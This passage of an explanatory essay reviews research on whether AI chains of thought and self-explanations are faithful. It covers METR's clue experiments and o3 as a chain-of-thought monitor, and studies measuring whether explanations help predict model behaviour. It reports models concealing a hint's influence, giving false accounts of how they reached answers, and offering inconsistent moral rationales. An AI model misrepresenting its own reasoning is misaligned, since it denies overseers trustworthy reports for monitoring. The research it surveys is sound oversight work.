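In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough by itself to explain an answer, but can be part of an explanation if other methods confirm it. This is a weaker claim than the title. One of their reasons is that models do many things in parallel. To work out 24 ÷ 3, a model may recall the answer, recognise the eight times table and do the division all at once, and a single series of sentences can describe at most one of these.

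They also treat some failures as worse than others. If a chain of thought hides the influence of a hint, they call it "actively misleading". If the model makes an error and silently corrects it, they consider the text partly useful, because the answer is right even though the reasoning shown is wrong. If the model takes a shortcut that it doesn't mention, they consider the text incomplete but not false, and useful once someone has validated it. That last judgement seems generous for one of their own examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it added two numbers.

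Barez and colleagues defend holding models to a higher standard than people, who also rationalise. They argue that in important matters others can check a person's reasons against documents and other evidence. They add that training can teach a model to conceal its aims, which isn't a normal part of educating people. Researchers may also inspect a model's activations, whereas they can't freely inspect a person's thoughts.

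Alona Fyshe takes a stricter view in *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an article for the Canadian AI institute Amii. Fyshe concludes that developers should not use chains of thought to ensure safety, or even to debug poor performance. But the article also reports that deleting or corrupting the reasoning greatly reduced accuracy on difficult tests. This suggests that the written reasoning contributes to the answers on hard problems, so a developer who ignored it would lose useful information.

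METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, is more optimistic. Its paper *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) examines whether a chain of thought contains enough information for developers to monitor a model, even if it leaves some things out. METR gave three models maths problems that the models had failed in all ten earlier attempts, along with a clue to the answer. A model that then got the answer right had almost certainly used the clue. Some clues stated the answer, while others took some working out, such as counting the characters in a phrase and adding 4,002.

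METR examined 21,272 responses in which the model needed written reasoning to make sense of the clue. Only three had a chain of thought that plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is lenient, since a model that claimed to have seen the numbers in a dream would pass if it showed the calculation. Under a stricter standard that required the model to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even with complicated clues.

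The researchers also had o3 read each problem and chain of thought, without the clue, and judge whether the model had used one. It caught 99.3% of the cases and wrongly flagged 3.8% of genuine solutions. It did almost as well when the clue was so simple that the model had no need to write about it. A reader can tell that something is wrong when a chain of thought reaches the answer to a very hard problem without solving it, even if the reader believes none of the reasons it gives.

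METR's findings have practical limits. Models often ignored the clues, so METR used what it calls a "rather unnatural prompt" to get them to use the clues. False alarms would also be a problem if models rarely used clues. If one response in 1,000 did, o3 would raise about 38 false alarms for every real case. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra can also do much more without writing anything down, so fewer tasks now require the written reasoning that METR found so informative.

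The two positions conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. METR accepts that nobody should take everything in a chain of thought at face value, and Barez and colleagues recommend using chains of thought for monitoring.

### Whether explanations help to predict a model

In the study by Karvonen and colleagues, models' explanations didn't help others to predict their behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, got a better result from a similar test. They asked 18 models questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease. Other models then predicted the answer for a slightly different patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

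score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The actual scores ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so every model's explanations helped somewhat.

However, another model's explanation of the same answer helped nearly as much. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations scored 35.9% and those from other companies' models scored 31.7%. For Claude 4.5, the figures were 30.2% and 28.0%. These models narrowly meet Nisbett and Wilson's standard of doing better than an outsider. Most of the benefit seems to come from having any sensible account of the decision.

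Between about 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models predicted the next answer wrongly. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car would go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, citing "the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men, so the principle can't explain both choices. Across all the models, explanations were least useful on these moral dilemmas (a score of 6.0%) and most useful on diabetes cases (42.8%).

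The results may differ because Karvonen and colleagues studied odd behaviour, whereas Mayne's team used short descriptions with a few standard features. Explanations may help least when a model does something strange, which is when people most want them. Training models to explain themselves didn't reliably fix this. After training, their explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

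People may benefit less than models do. In Hong and Roth (2026), *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Their accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference of about 14 predictions out of 700 that could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Hong and Roth describe cases in which a persuasive but irrelevant detail led someone to abandon a correct prediction. One volunteer read an explanation comparing postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs and took it as a sign that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

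### What a reader can infer

One invented source shows that a claim lacks the support it appears to have, and that nobody caught the problem before the reader did. The reader then has good reason to look up every other reference in the response, since they are probably about the same poorly remembered subject. The claim may still be true, and the model may have reached it by the reasoning it gave. A single response is also little evidence of how a model usually behaves. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give different answers and explanations when given the same prompt twice, and argues against treating one run as definitive evidence of faithfulness.

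A high fabrication rate over many requests shows that a model tends to make up missing information when it should acknowledge the gap. That is a reason to doubt other details it gives from memory, such as dates and page numbers. It is a weaker reason to doubt the model's account of how it reached an answer, because a model can give an inaccurate account even when no information is missing. A low rate isn't a reason to trust that account, either. Search tools remove most invented references, but the model that cited a Batman episode for a fact about Heath Ledger was working from real documents.

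An invented source doesn't show whether a particular reason affected a particular answer, and neither does a high rate of invented sources. Users can sometimes test this themselves. Someone who suspects that a chatbot is just agreeing with them can ask the question again in several new conversations, leaving out their opinion. If the new answers consistently differ from the original, their opinion affected the original answer, whether or not the chatbot gave that opinion as a reason.
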